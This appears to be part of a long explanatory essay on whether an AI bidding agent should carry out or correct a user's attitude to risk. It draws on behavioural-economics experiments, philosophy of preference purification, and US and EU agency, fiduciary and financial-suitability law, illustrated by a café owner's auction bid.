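Regret could explain this. Someone who sells the ticket and then sees it pay $4 has missed a profit, just like someone who bids too low. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok show that a person who cares about average earnings and regret should name a price of

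4 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the same number as in the bidding formula. The café owner's $300 bid implies a ρ of one-third, so if regret is the cause she should hold out for $3. If the cause is risk aversion with an r of one-third, she should sell for as little as 50 cents. Unlike her bids, her asking price could therefore tell the two explanations apart.

The evidence is less clear-cut. Regret theory predicts an average slope of −0.48, which fits the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to almost zero. Confusion would also produce a negative slope. A person who names high numbers whenever someone asks for a price will look risk-averse as a bidder and risk-seeking as a seller. The selling task has the same logic as a second-price auction, which people often get wrong. So when two formats disagree, at least one of them is measuring something other than a taste for certainty. The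 agent can't tell which, and it shouldn't average the two.

### Does she change her mind on reflection?

A more direct approach is to show people where their choices conflict and let them decide what to do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates. Participants first read abstract rules and said whether they wanted each one to make choices for them. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Between 82% and 90% wanted each of the six standard rules. Only 11% on average wanted the opposite rules, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to catch people who would agree to anything.

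The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict on one screen and could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. All these decisions could affect their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
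|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised and corrected. That seems fair for transitivity, but less so for independence, the rule that matters most for attitudes to risk. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the choice unchanged, and the Allais-type switches break it. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 500 people online, who changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as readily as to fit independence. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery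 choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

A user who changes a choice after being shown a rule may therefore be deferring to the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 paper on the same question, says that both existing approaches involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". An agent would have the same problem, and it would be worse if the user thinks of the agent as the expert.

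In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried not to preach, so they never stated a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same choice in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and the equivalent one-stage gamble. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. They also had students review pairs of answers that already agreed, as a placebo.

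The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. This is better evidence that the students were correcting errors, because students who merely wanted to please would have changed more of the placebo pairs. It isn't conclusive, since students could still have guessed that a mismatch was bad. In 46% of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which could mean that the procedure uncovered a preference or that it created one.

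Benjamin and colleagues estimate that random error in people's choices fell by 70% after they reflected, but they found no systematic change in average risk aversion. The second finding is the most useful for the café owner's agent, because it gives a builder little reason to expect that users will settle on the risk-neutral bid once they have thought about it.

One kind of inconsistency also persisted. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option themselves, at a rate of about 14% both at the start and at the end. The 2020 abstract describes this exception as related to regret. A simple account of regret doesn't explain the students' choices, because they didn't all shift in the same direction, but people don't readily call it an error to compare an outcome with what might have been.

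### Does the pattern survive without risk?

If people make the same "cautious" choice when nothing is uncertain, the cause can't be a dislike of uncertainty. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the person received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

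People made the familiar errors with both lotteries and mirrors, valuing likely gains at less than their average and unlikely gains at more. The errors were about as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and people who made larger errors with one also tended to make larger errors with the other. Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of the calculation, and that policy should not treat them as preferences. An agent that accepted this conclusion would have grounds to correct much of its users' caution.

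Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and blamed a confusing design. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions, and their answers were very noisy. Oprea replied that the finding holds for average valuations even among the other 25%, and that the median, which his critics rely on, summarises the valuations poorly.

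The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues support the critics. In their riskless tasks, participants at first showed much the same pattern as Oprea's, taking the "safe" option 64% of the time, compared with 76% when there was real risk. When people had to write down the odds and payments before choosing, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed as strong in the risky ones. Many participants had apparently mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. Some may also have avoided the option that needed arithmetic out of caution, because they didn't trust their own sums.

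A version of this test for the café owner would offer her three-quarters of $100 or half of $200, both for certain. Before interpreting her choice, the agent should make sure she has understood that neither option is a gamble. If she picks the first, she has trouble with the arithmetic, and her $300 bid may come from the same trouble. If she picks the second, as she probably will, the agent can rule out only that mistake.

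### What avoiding regret is worth

If none of these checks finds a mistake and the buyer simply hates losing an auction she could have won, her regret will be as real as a loss of money. A bid that spares her some of that regret can be worth its cost.

In the worked example, raising the bid from 40 to 46 reduces her expected profit by 0.53 and cuts the profit she can expect to miss from 4.20 to 2.25. If she feels no winner regret, the higher bid is worth it when

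β × (4.20 − 2.25) > 0.53

so β has to be above about 0.27. Missing a dollar of profit must feel at least as bad as losing 27 cents. At exactly 0.27 the two bids are equally good, and she would do better with a bid of 43. A bid of 46 is the best one only if β is 0.64.

That 0.64 comes from bids, so at most it measures the regret people expected. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004) that people expect more regret than they feel. Students overestimated how much worse they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it, and subway riders made the same error about just missing a train. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying insurance they don't need, because they are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

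For this buyer, the higher bid still beats 40 if she feels at least 42% of the regret she expected, since 0.27 is 42% of 0.64. Gilbert's studies can't settle whether she will, because they compare near misses with clear ones without measuring the regret from either in money, and because missing a train is different from losing an auction. An agent that bids for her regularly could find out more by asking how bad a particular loss would feel and asking again afterward, although the second question may remind her of what she missed.

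### When the agent places the bid

A buyer may feel a different amount of regret when an agent bids for her. If she loses with her own bid of 40, she has only herself to blame. If the agent chose the 40, she may blame the agent and feel less regret, or she may blame herself for trusting it and feel more, especially if she had told it to make sure of winning. An estimate of the weight she gives to regret, based on bids she placed herself, could therefore be too high or too low for bids the agent places.

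The agent also affects what she learns afterwards, which may change how much she minds losing. If it reports only that she lost, a β estimated from people who saw how much they had missed is probably too high for her, and a bid of 46 would protect her from a feeling she wouldn't have.

If the agent tells her how much she overpaid, the calculation changes again. Raising the bid from 40 to 46 increases her average overpayment from 4.80 to 7.28, and this increase is larger than the reduction in missed profit. If each overpaid dollar feels like losing another 30 cents, the weight on missed profit at which the higher bid breaks even rises from 0.27 to about 0.65. With a β of 0.64, her best bid then falls from 46 to 43.

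## The case for carrying out the user's attitude and the case for correcting it

Suppose the agent has checked the café owner's $300 bid for the grinder. Her choices between gambles show a mild dislike of risk, which would lead her to bid $228 if she had the odds right. She also believes that nobody bids under $168 for a grinder like this one, although her rival is as likely to bid $50 as $350. Together, her dislike of risk and her false belief explain the $300 exactly. The agent can carry out her attitude and bid $300, for an average profit of $75. It can correct her belief but keep her dislike of risk and bid $228, for an average profit of $98. Or it can correct her belief and disregard her dislike of risk and bid $200, for an average profit of $100.

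Which bid an agent should place depends on what is good for the user and on who has the right to decide, so the agent cannot find the answer by testing her choices further.

### The user's authority over her own affairs

The case for $300 begins with the café owner spending her own money on her own café. The decision is hers, so someone who acts for her should decide as she would have. Overriding her for her own good, without her consent, would be paternalism. *Merely Means Paternalist?* (Thoma, 2023) sets out four common reasons for opposing paternalism. First, what is good for people may just be getting what they prefer. Second, people usually know better than outsiders what is good for them. Third, those in authority should stay neutral between different ideas of a good life. Fourth, overriding someone's judgement about their own affairs may wrong them even if they benefit, for example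 because it is insulting.

The first two reasons are weak when the user has the odds wrong. An agent with records of thousands of auctions can estimate more accurately than she can how often a $200 bid wins, and if she wants profit, a bid based on a false belief doesn't serve that goal. The other two reasons still hold, but they don't require the agent to bid $300 without comment. It would respect her authority just as well by telling her the odds and letting her decide.

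Robert Sugden, an economist who helped develop regret theory, defends people's choices without assuming that those choices reveal stable preferences. In 2004 he proposed an "opportunity criterion", which values people's opportunities to choose, whatever their preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, add that people who know their choices vary with circumstances might still want whoever acts for them to respect those choices. The café owner may bid high the day after losing an auction and low a week later, and consider both bids hers to make.

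Once a user has handed over her bidding, she no longer chooses the bids, and Sugden's criterion, which concerns opportunities, doesn't determine which bid the agent should place. A defender could reply that the agent should let her see and change each bid. The criterion is then more useful for designing the agent's controls than for calculating its bids.

### Is caution irrational?

Expected utility theory doesn't give an agent grounds to correct the café owner's caution as irrational, because bidding $300 is consistent with the theory if her utility is the cube root of her profit. The theory does rule out some combinations of choices, such as Allais-type switches.

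The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that even these switches are errors. In a passage from 2013 that Rethink Priorities quote, Buchak argues that two people can value the same outcomes equally and still differ in how they pursue them. One may think that "guaranteeing themselves something of moderate value" serves their aims better than a small chance of something excellent. In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

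u(worse) + w(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the chance of the better outcome and w(p) is the weight the person gives to that chance. If w(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. With more than two outcomes, each step up counts according to the chance of getting at least that much.

Suppose the café owner values every dollar equally but gives each chance a weight equal to its cube. A $300 bid is worth 0.42 × $100, or $42, to her, and a $200 bid is worth 0.125 × $200, or $25. She values no other bid more than the $300 one. A milder weighting, with a power of 1.2 instead of 3, produces an Allais-type switch. She prefers a sure $30, which she values at 30, to a gamble with a 20% chance of $40 and a 75% chance of $30, which she values at 29.7. When a 75% chance of $30 is removed from both options, she prefers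 the remaining 20% chance of $40, which she values at 5.8, to the remaining 25% chance of $30, which she values at 5.7.

Critics reply that the right series of trades can leave someone with such preferences with a sure loss. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers this kind of argument the most persuasive case for expected utility theory. The danger is greater for an agent that deals with strangers all day than for a person who buys a few machines a year. However, people can avoid these losses without having consistent preferences, since, as Infante and colleagues point out, someone who never trades is also safe. A builder could have the agent refuse any series of trades that guarantees a loss, while still following the user's attitude to risk on single bids.

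If Buchak is right, an agent that always bids risk-neutrally would override a reasonable attitude to risk in most of its users. Rethink Priorities cites experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, depending on the conditions.

### What an informed person would choose

The argument for correcting the user's attitude is that an agent should make its user better off, and that this means getting her what she would choose if she understood her situation, which may differ from what she chooses now. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a version of this argument in *Nudge*. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and treat a decision as poor if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete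 self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also supports working out what people would prefer without their mistakes, a method economists now call preference purification.

Some choices are plainly mistakes. Infante and colleagues reject purification in general, but they accept that households err when they pay more than they need to for exactly the same energy. Few purchases can be judged by such a clear standard. Infante and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't establish which price is right, and an agent that buys and sells for the same user would need to know.

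Even if the agent could tell what an informed user would choose, it might not be entitled to act on that without asking. Hausman accepts purified preferences as a measure of welfare but, in a paper with Brynn Welch, objects to steering people by exploiting flaws in their decision-making because this, unlike rational persuasion, reduces their control over their own choices. On this view, even if $200 were the better bid for the café owner, the agent could still have no right to place it without her knowledge.

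### Taking the biases out of a set of choices

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) gives the most precise method of purification. It addresses cases where a professional has to decide for a client, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory.

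The method first describes the patient's answers with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose. The model has a utility curve, a weight w(p) for each probability, and a number λ for how much more losses count than equal gains. The doctor then keeps the utility curve, sets λ to 1 and w(p) to p, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

The café owner's r of 0.76 came from her saying that $40 was the least she would accept instead of a coin toss for $100. Now suppose her other choices show that she gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. Her answer about the coin toss then means that

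40^r = 0.42 × 100^r

so r is about 0.95, and her corrected bid is $205 instead of $228. Nearly all of her caution was in the weight, and the method has removed it. It would also change how the machine shop negotiates. The owner who counted each dollar of loss double has a λ of 2 and won't accept less than $86,667 for the risky job. With λ set to 1, an agent would settle for anything above $80,000.

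Bleichrodt and colleagues tested their correction on two standard ways of measuring utility. In one, people state which sure outcome is as good as a given gamble. In the other, they state what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. The two normally give different results, but after the correction they agreed. This is good evidence that the correction captures something systematic in how people choose, but it isn't evidence that the weights it removes are a mistake, since Buchak considers weights of the same kind a legitimate attitude to risk.

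### The missing inner chooser

Infante and colleagues question whether there is an error to correct. Someone who has just been told that an outcome has a 1% chance will say so if asked. They seem to have the probability wrong only when their behavior is compared with a theory they may never have tried to follow. In this view, purification assumes that everyone contains a perfectly rational chooser whom ordinary psychology prevents from getting what it wants.

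A user need not have a true preference beneath the bias for an agent to act on. "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is at the front. With Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every fact on record, Joe would know exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this might not settle which is better overall. If it didn't, he could still take whatever was at the front without making an error. Similarly, a café owner who knows all the odds might bid more when the screen shows missed profits than when it shows average profits, and neither bid need reflect a true preference.

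Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purifying a person's preferences without assuming an inner chooser who already holds the purified ones. The defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. Purified preferences can then be those the person ought to have to be consistent.

Thoma (2026) accepts that people ought to be consistent but finds purifying their preferences hopeless in many cases, because there can be several ways to become consistent. Someone who makes an Allais-type switch could become more cautious about the unlikely prizes or less cautious about the sure one, and often nothing about the person determines which correction is right. Thoma warns that whoever does the correcting then tends to choose based on their own values, such as a liking for healthy food or for risk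 neutrality. A provider could choose whichever correction earns it more commission.

Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather discuss the inconsistencies with the client, and propose the correction for when this isn't possible. The café owner's agent can send her a message, so the argument for calculating her purified preferences is much weaker than it was for the doctor's unconscious patient. The argument is stronger in online advertising, where an agent bids too often to ask about each auction, but even there the agent could ask about a few typical ones in advance.

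When an agent has to tidy up inconsistent choices, Infante and colleagues suggest regularisation, which means adjusting the data to fit a usable model without claiming to have found what the person really wants. In a later paper, Sugden recommends it for public decisions because it makes the decision-maker's own value judgements explicit. A provider could follow this advice by telling users that its agent bids for the highest average profit, instead of telling them that this is what they truly prefer.

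### Correcting beliefs and leaving tastes alone

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose correcting less. They would respect a person's choices except where something demonstrably impaired them, such as a failure to take in the relevant information. If the remaining choices all favour one option over another, they treat that option as better for the person. If those choices conflict, they don't rank the options.

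The café owner's agent could apply this rule by asking her several times to choose between bids of $200 and $300, sometimes showing her average profit and sometimes the profit she would miss. It would ignore any choice she made while believing that nobody bids under $168. If she picks $300 on both screens, the agent should bid $300. If her answer changes with the screen, the rule doesn't help. Thoma considers this a strength, because the owner's interests may really be unsettled, and a rule that always picked a bid would hide that. But the agent has to bid something before the auction closes. It could ask the owner to decide, or use a default she agreed to earlier.

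Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from their choices between gambles, compare those beliefs with the true frequencies, and work out what the same people would have chosen with correct beliefs. For the café owner, this method gives the bid of $228.

The $228 bid comes close to what each side of the debate wants. Lowering her bid from $300 to $228 raises her average profit by $23 and corrects only a factual error. Lowering it further to $200 would add just $2, and the agent would have to override her dislike of risk. Once she has the odds right, a mild dislike of risk reduces her profit only slightly, but a strong one reduces it more. If dislike of risk alone explained the $300 bid, correcting her beliefs would change nothing, and she would gain the full $25 only if the agent were allowed to override that preference.

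Regret makes it harder to separate beliefs from tastes. If the café owner bids high because she expects to feel terrible after losing, but would soon get over it, she has a false belief about her own feelings. An agent could claim to be correcting that belief when it lowers her bid. To support that claim, it would need good evidence about how she feels after losing, which is much harder to get than evidence about how often a bid of $200 wins.

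### Whose total matters

A provider that chooses its agents' attitude to risk influences thousands of bids at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that controlling so many decisions can change which attitude is reasonable. An agent could stand in for its user, who would have faced one decision, or for a designer or regulator, who controls a great many. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom the agent should stand in for.

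In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the sure rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But always choosing it looks unreasonably cautious as a policy for 100 such cases, each independent of the others. That policy saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% probability of saving fewer than 100.

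The same calculation works for grinders. Suppose the agents bid in separate auctions, each just like the café owner's.

| Number of auctions | Average total profit, bids of $200 | Average total profit, bids of $300 | Chance that bids of $200 earn less in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $75 | 25% |
| 10 | $1,000 | $750 | 13% |
| 100 | $10,000 | $7,500 | 0.1% |

A chain of cafés that places all 100 bids receives their combined result. Bidding $300 each time costs the chain about $2,500 and gives it almost no protection. Its agent has a good reason to point this out, even if the manager would choose $300 in any single auction.

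If 100 café owners bid once each, nobody receives the total. About 75 of them get a grinder if they all bid $300, and about 50 if they all bid $200. The larger profits of those who win at $200 don't compensate the 25 or so who would have won only at $300. Each owner faces the same odds as if the other 99 didn't exist, and Thoma notes that a cautious user would have no reason to endorse the change.

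The owners would have a reason if the provider pooled their profits and paid everyone an equal share. Each owner could then expect about $100, give or take $10, which anyone who likes certainty would prefer to a 75% chance of $100. Without pooling, the higher total mainly helps a provider that wants to advertise its users' average savings.

Users' interests also change when they bid against one another. If rivals are equally prone to regret, they all pay more without winning more often, so a provider that lowered all their bids together would leave each of them better off by their own standards. Thoma allows that users could accept a common setting when they gain from coordination, as they would here. However, the gain would come from the seller, and competition authorities might regard the coordination as collusion.

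Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If agents stand in for their users, designers have to accept combined results across users that are almost certainly worse than they could have been. If agents stand in for designers, a company takes over decisions that people used to make themselves, and users have to live with gambles they would have refused. Thoma also thinks it would be unfair to hold people responsible for choices that make sense only from someone else's position. AI developers have often adopted the designer's position without discussing it, because the standard approach is to build systems that maximise the expected value of some goal, as Google's Smart Bidding does.

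A marketplace agent that serves many people who each bid rarely should probably follow each user's own attitude to risk. The strongest argument for taking the designer's position instead is that it improves the total result across all users, but each user receives only the results of their own few bids. Thoma suggests that agents acting for users should have adjustable risk settings, since reasonable people differ about risk.

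### Representatives and tools

Rethink Priorities ties the choice to the kind of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results, and its developer may fix or tightly limit its attitude to risk. The papers set out three possible rules for anyone who takes risks on another's behalf: the agent must defer to the user's attitude, must adopt a particular attitude whatever the user thinks, or may use any reasonable one.

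The right rule depends partly on why the user cares about risk. In one of the papers' examples, a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. The client has lost nothing if caution was only a strategy for getting money, but has lost something despite the profit if they also mind having risks taken with their savings. The café owner could likewise object to a $200 bid even after it wins.

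Rethink Priorities finds deferring to the user's attitude to risk most plausible for agents that act as representatives, for instance by sending emails in the user's name. But in a negotiation, an agent that is visibly bolder than the cautious seller it represents can get a better deal by the seller's own standards. An agent can therefore serve its user's attitude to risk without copying it, as long as it judges the results by that attitude.

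What deference requires is also unclear when a user's attitudes conflict. Someone who always picks the safest investment because they fear losses is likely to retire with less money. If they are just as anxious about having too little in retirement, an adviser can't defer to both worries.

Buchak has argued that when a person's risk attitude is unknown, we should choose for them using the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This rule may suit medical decisions, but if a bidding agent used it as a default, new users would pay more in first-price auctions and usually concede sooner in negotiations. A provider that takes a share of the price would earn more from the higher bids.

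Rethink Priorities also doubts that developers can measure attitudes precisely enough to copy them, and suggests sorting users into a few broad risk classes as a starting point. Ellis and Huang's later results are more encouraging, but they concern gambles rather than purchases.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Carrying out the user's attitude and correcting it both assume that the agent should satisfy the user's preferences, either as they are now or in an improved form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, so their preferences change over time and conflict between situations. It also argues that expected utility theory can't solve this problem, because rational people need not follow the theory and it doesn't show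 which preferences are acceptable.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, rather than people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help set those standards. A general assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would. A good human assistant who knew that grinders often sell for under $200 would tell the café owner and ask whether she still wanted to bid $300. By this standard, an agent that bids either $300 or $200 without telling her has failed, whichever bid she would have preferred.

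A standard of conduct doesn't always determine how much to bid, though. If the café owner tells the agent to use its own judgement, the agent still needs some attitude to risk, and it is again unclear whose attitude that should be. Agreeing on the standards could also be difficult, since the seller would like every buyer's agent to bid high.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a user's preferences can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Bidding for a grinder is probably such a task, because the café owner can say what it is worth to her in dollars. Negotiating the lease on her café may not be, if she has never had to decide how much rent she would pay to stay near her regular customers.

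## What agency and fiduciary law require

US law already expects people who buy or sell for a client to pass on the relevant facts and then follow the client's decision, which is roughly what a good assistant would do. They are fiduciaries, meaning they must act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. It is much less certain whether the café owner could hold anyone to that standard when software bids for her.

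### Who owes the duty

In law, an agent is a person or a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) gives the example of a consultant whom a supermarket chain hires to choose and buy its cash registers. If the café owner hired someone to bid for the grinder, that person would also be her legal agent.

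Bidding software can't be a user's legal agent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. Software also has no assets to compensate the user with. The provider could be the user's legal agent, but they think courts are unlikely to recognize it as one, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to impose a fiduciary duty on providers instead.

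This may overstate the problem of control. The Restatement's definition doesn't require control to be direct, and a café owner who can set, change and withdraw a limit has about as much control as she would have over a human buyer. Showing that the provider consented is probably harder. A company that advertises an agent to negotiate for you seems to have agreed to act for you, but its terms of service are unlikely to confirm this.

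In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the terms included a duty of loyalty or expressly denied an agency relationship with the user, but their warnings, disclaimers and liability caps left most of the risk with the user. In its agreement for business customers, OpenAI goes further and states that the parties "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". A company that builds a bidding agent on one of these models can write different terms for its own users.

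A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a relationship is an agency, because under the Restatement that depends on the facts of the relationship, not on what the parties call it. Courts may also scrutinize a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the software, according to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software had functioned as an agent of the employers using it. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence in California that the AI itself caused the harm.

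Some software companies want to be legal agents. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to outsiders whose help the lawyer needs. Greenwood points out that companies selling software to law firms routinely accept a limited agency role so that their customers keep this protection. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* suggests that accepting fiduciary duties could attract ordinary users too, but the providers of the general assistants in Greenwood's survey have not tried this so far.

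### The duties, applied to a $300 bid

Suppose a provider has agreed to be the café owner's legal agent. She dreads losing and tells the provider to bid $300. The provider's records show that a bid of $200 would win half the time.

Under the Restatement, the provider must act loyally for her benefit in everything connected with the relationship. It must not take a benefit from a third party, act for the other side or use her confidential information for its own purposes. The provider acts loyally if it bids $300 because she asked for it, even if the bid is a poor one, but it is disloyal if it keeps quiet about the $200 because a higher price earns it more.

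The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and more from an agent with special knowledge. A provider with records of thousands of auctions has such knowledge. It should at least check the auction format, since a first-price strategy in a second-price auction costs the user money whatever her attitude to risk. No established standard yet exists for how well bidding software normally performs. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks describes a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to judge AI systems by objective standards, because software has no intentions for a court to examine. Under that approach, a provider couldn't excuse a careless bid by showing that nobody had meant to place it.

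The duty of obedience covers "all lawful instructions", and a bid that wastes money is lawful. The provider's freedom to bid differently therefore depends on what the user said.

| Instruction | What the provider may do |
|---|---|
| "Bid $300" | Bid $300 |
| "Bid up to $300" | Choose any bid up to $300, with care |
| "Make sure we get it" | Bid what it reasonably believes she wants |
| "Use your judgement" | Choose any bid that a careful agent might |

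If she had said only "make sure we get it", the provider wouldn't have to take her words literally and bid $400, because under the Restatement a legal agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. If the provider knew that she normally bids about three-quarters of an item's value, it could reasonably read her words as an instruction to bid $300. It would be hard to read them as permission to bid $200, which loses half the time.

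The provider must also make a reasonable effort to give her facts that matter to the decision. LawShelf describes this duty as a reasonable attempt to provide relevant facts, while vLex's *Chapter 3-13 Agency Actions* is stricter and calls for all known material facts that might affect the principal's rights. The chance that a $200 bid wins is material under either version.

### When obedience and care seem to conflict

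The provider must either bid $300, which it knows is a poor bid, or ignore a direct order by bidding $200. The Restatement favours obedience here, because the duty of care is subject to any agreement between the principal and agent, while the duty to follow lawful instructions has no exception for unwise ones. A provider that finds the order foolish can argue with her or resign, but it can't place a different bid without telling her.

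The provider can remove most of the conflict by telling her how often each bid wins and what it earns on average. If she still wants to bid $300 once she knows this, that bid is consistent with both the duty of care and the duty to follow her instructions. If she had believed that nobody bids under $168, she may well lower her bid to $228 herself. The law therefore leads to much the same result as the ethical argument for correcting beliefs and leaving tastes alone, except that she makes the correction.

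The duty to inform has limits. If the provider also bids for the café owner's rival, it will know the rival's limit but can't tell her, because it owes the rival confidentiality. The provider also has to distinguish facts from guesses. Evidence that people generally overestimate their future regret doesn't establish how she will feel about losing this grinder. If she says she doesn't want to hear the odds every time, the provider can stop telling her.

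According to vLex, someone whose agent breaches these duties can recover actual damages, and may also recover the agent's fee or any profit it made. For one grinder, the damages would be tiny. If the provider's silence kept the user from lowering her bid to $228, it cost her about $23 on average, and she would have to discover the loss before she could sue. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could enforce a duty of loyalty. Kolt (2026) also argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail for AI agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

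### How financial law treats a client's attitude to risk

Agency law has no specific rules on attitudes to risk, but financial regulators have written detailed ones. Although these don't cover ordinary consumer purchases, they show what lawmakers have let professionals do when a client's attitude to risk seems wrong.

| Rule | When it applies | What happens if the client's choice is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
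| US Regulation Best Interest (2019) | A broker recommends an investment to a retail customer | The broker must not recommend it, but may carry out the customer's order |
| US Investment Advisers Act (1940) | An adviser gives advice or manages a client's money | The adviser must advise in the client's best interest, and the client can decline the advice |
| EU suitability rule (MiFID II, 2014) | A firm gives advice or manages a client's investments | The firm must not recommend it or buy it for the client |
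| EU appropriateness rule (MiFID II, 2014) | A client orders a complex product without advice | The firm must warn the client, who may go ahead |
| US Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994) | A trustee invests for a beneficiary | The trustee decides |

In 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance applying the adviser's duty to automated advisers, which usually learn about a client's attitude to risk from an online questionnaire. The staff suggested that firms consider whether the questions are clear, and alert clients whose answers contradict one another. If a client picks a portfolio that doesn't match their stated goals, the program might display a warning or explain why it recommended another. The staff did not suggest that the program change the client's choice. A bidding agent could do almost the same, for instance by pointing out that $300 is a strange bid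 for someone who has said she wants the highest average profit.

EU firms have to consider both a client's risk tolerance, which is how much risk the client is willing to take, and their capacity for loss, which is how much they can afford to lose. An investment has to fit both, so the lower one sets the limit. A car seller who enjoys a gamble but needs the money by Friday has a high tolerance and a low capacity. Under a similar rule for negotiating agents, the seller's agent couldn't risk the sale by holding out for $9,300, however bold the seller felt.

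By contrast, missing out on a grinder would do the café owner little harm, but she would hate it. An EU adviser couldn't use her high capacity for risk as a reason to take more risk than she is willing to accept. The adviser would also have to make sure she understood the risks, which she doesn't while she has the odds wrong. Applied to her bid, the suitability rule would therefore favour $228 over the risk-neutral $200.

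A trustee would have good grounds to bid $200. Trustees must consider the beneficiary's circumstances, but they judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and $100 more or less on a grinder hardly matters compared with everything else a café owner has. The law lets a trustee override the beneficiary because the trustee legally owns the property and is bound by the terms of the trust. Whoever set up the trust chose this arrangement, often for someone too young or too ill to manage money. A café owner who downloads an app has not agreed to be overridden in this way.

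In trust law, courts judge a trustee's decision by what the trustee knew at the time, not by how it turned out. Providers might like to borrow this rule for their agents. Under it, an agent that bids $228 with its user's agreement and loses to a bid of $240 has done nothing wrong.

### When the provider profits from overbidding

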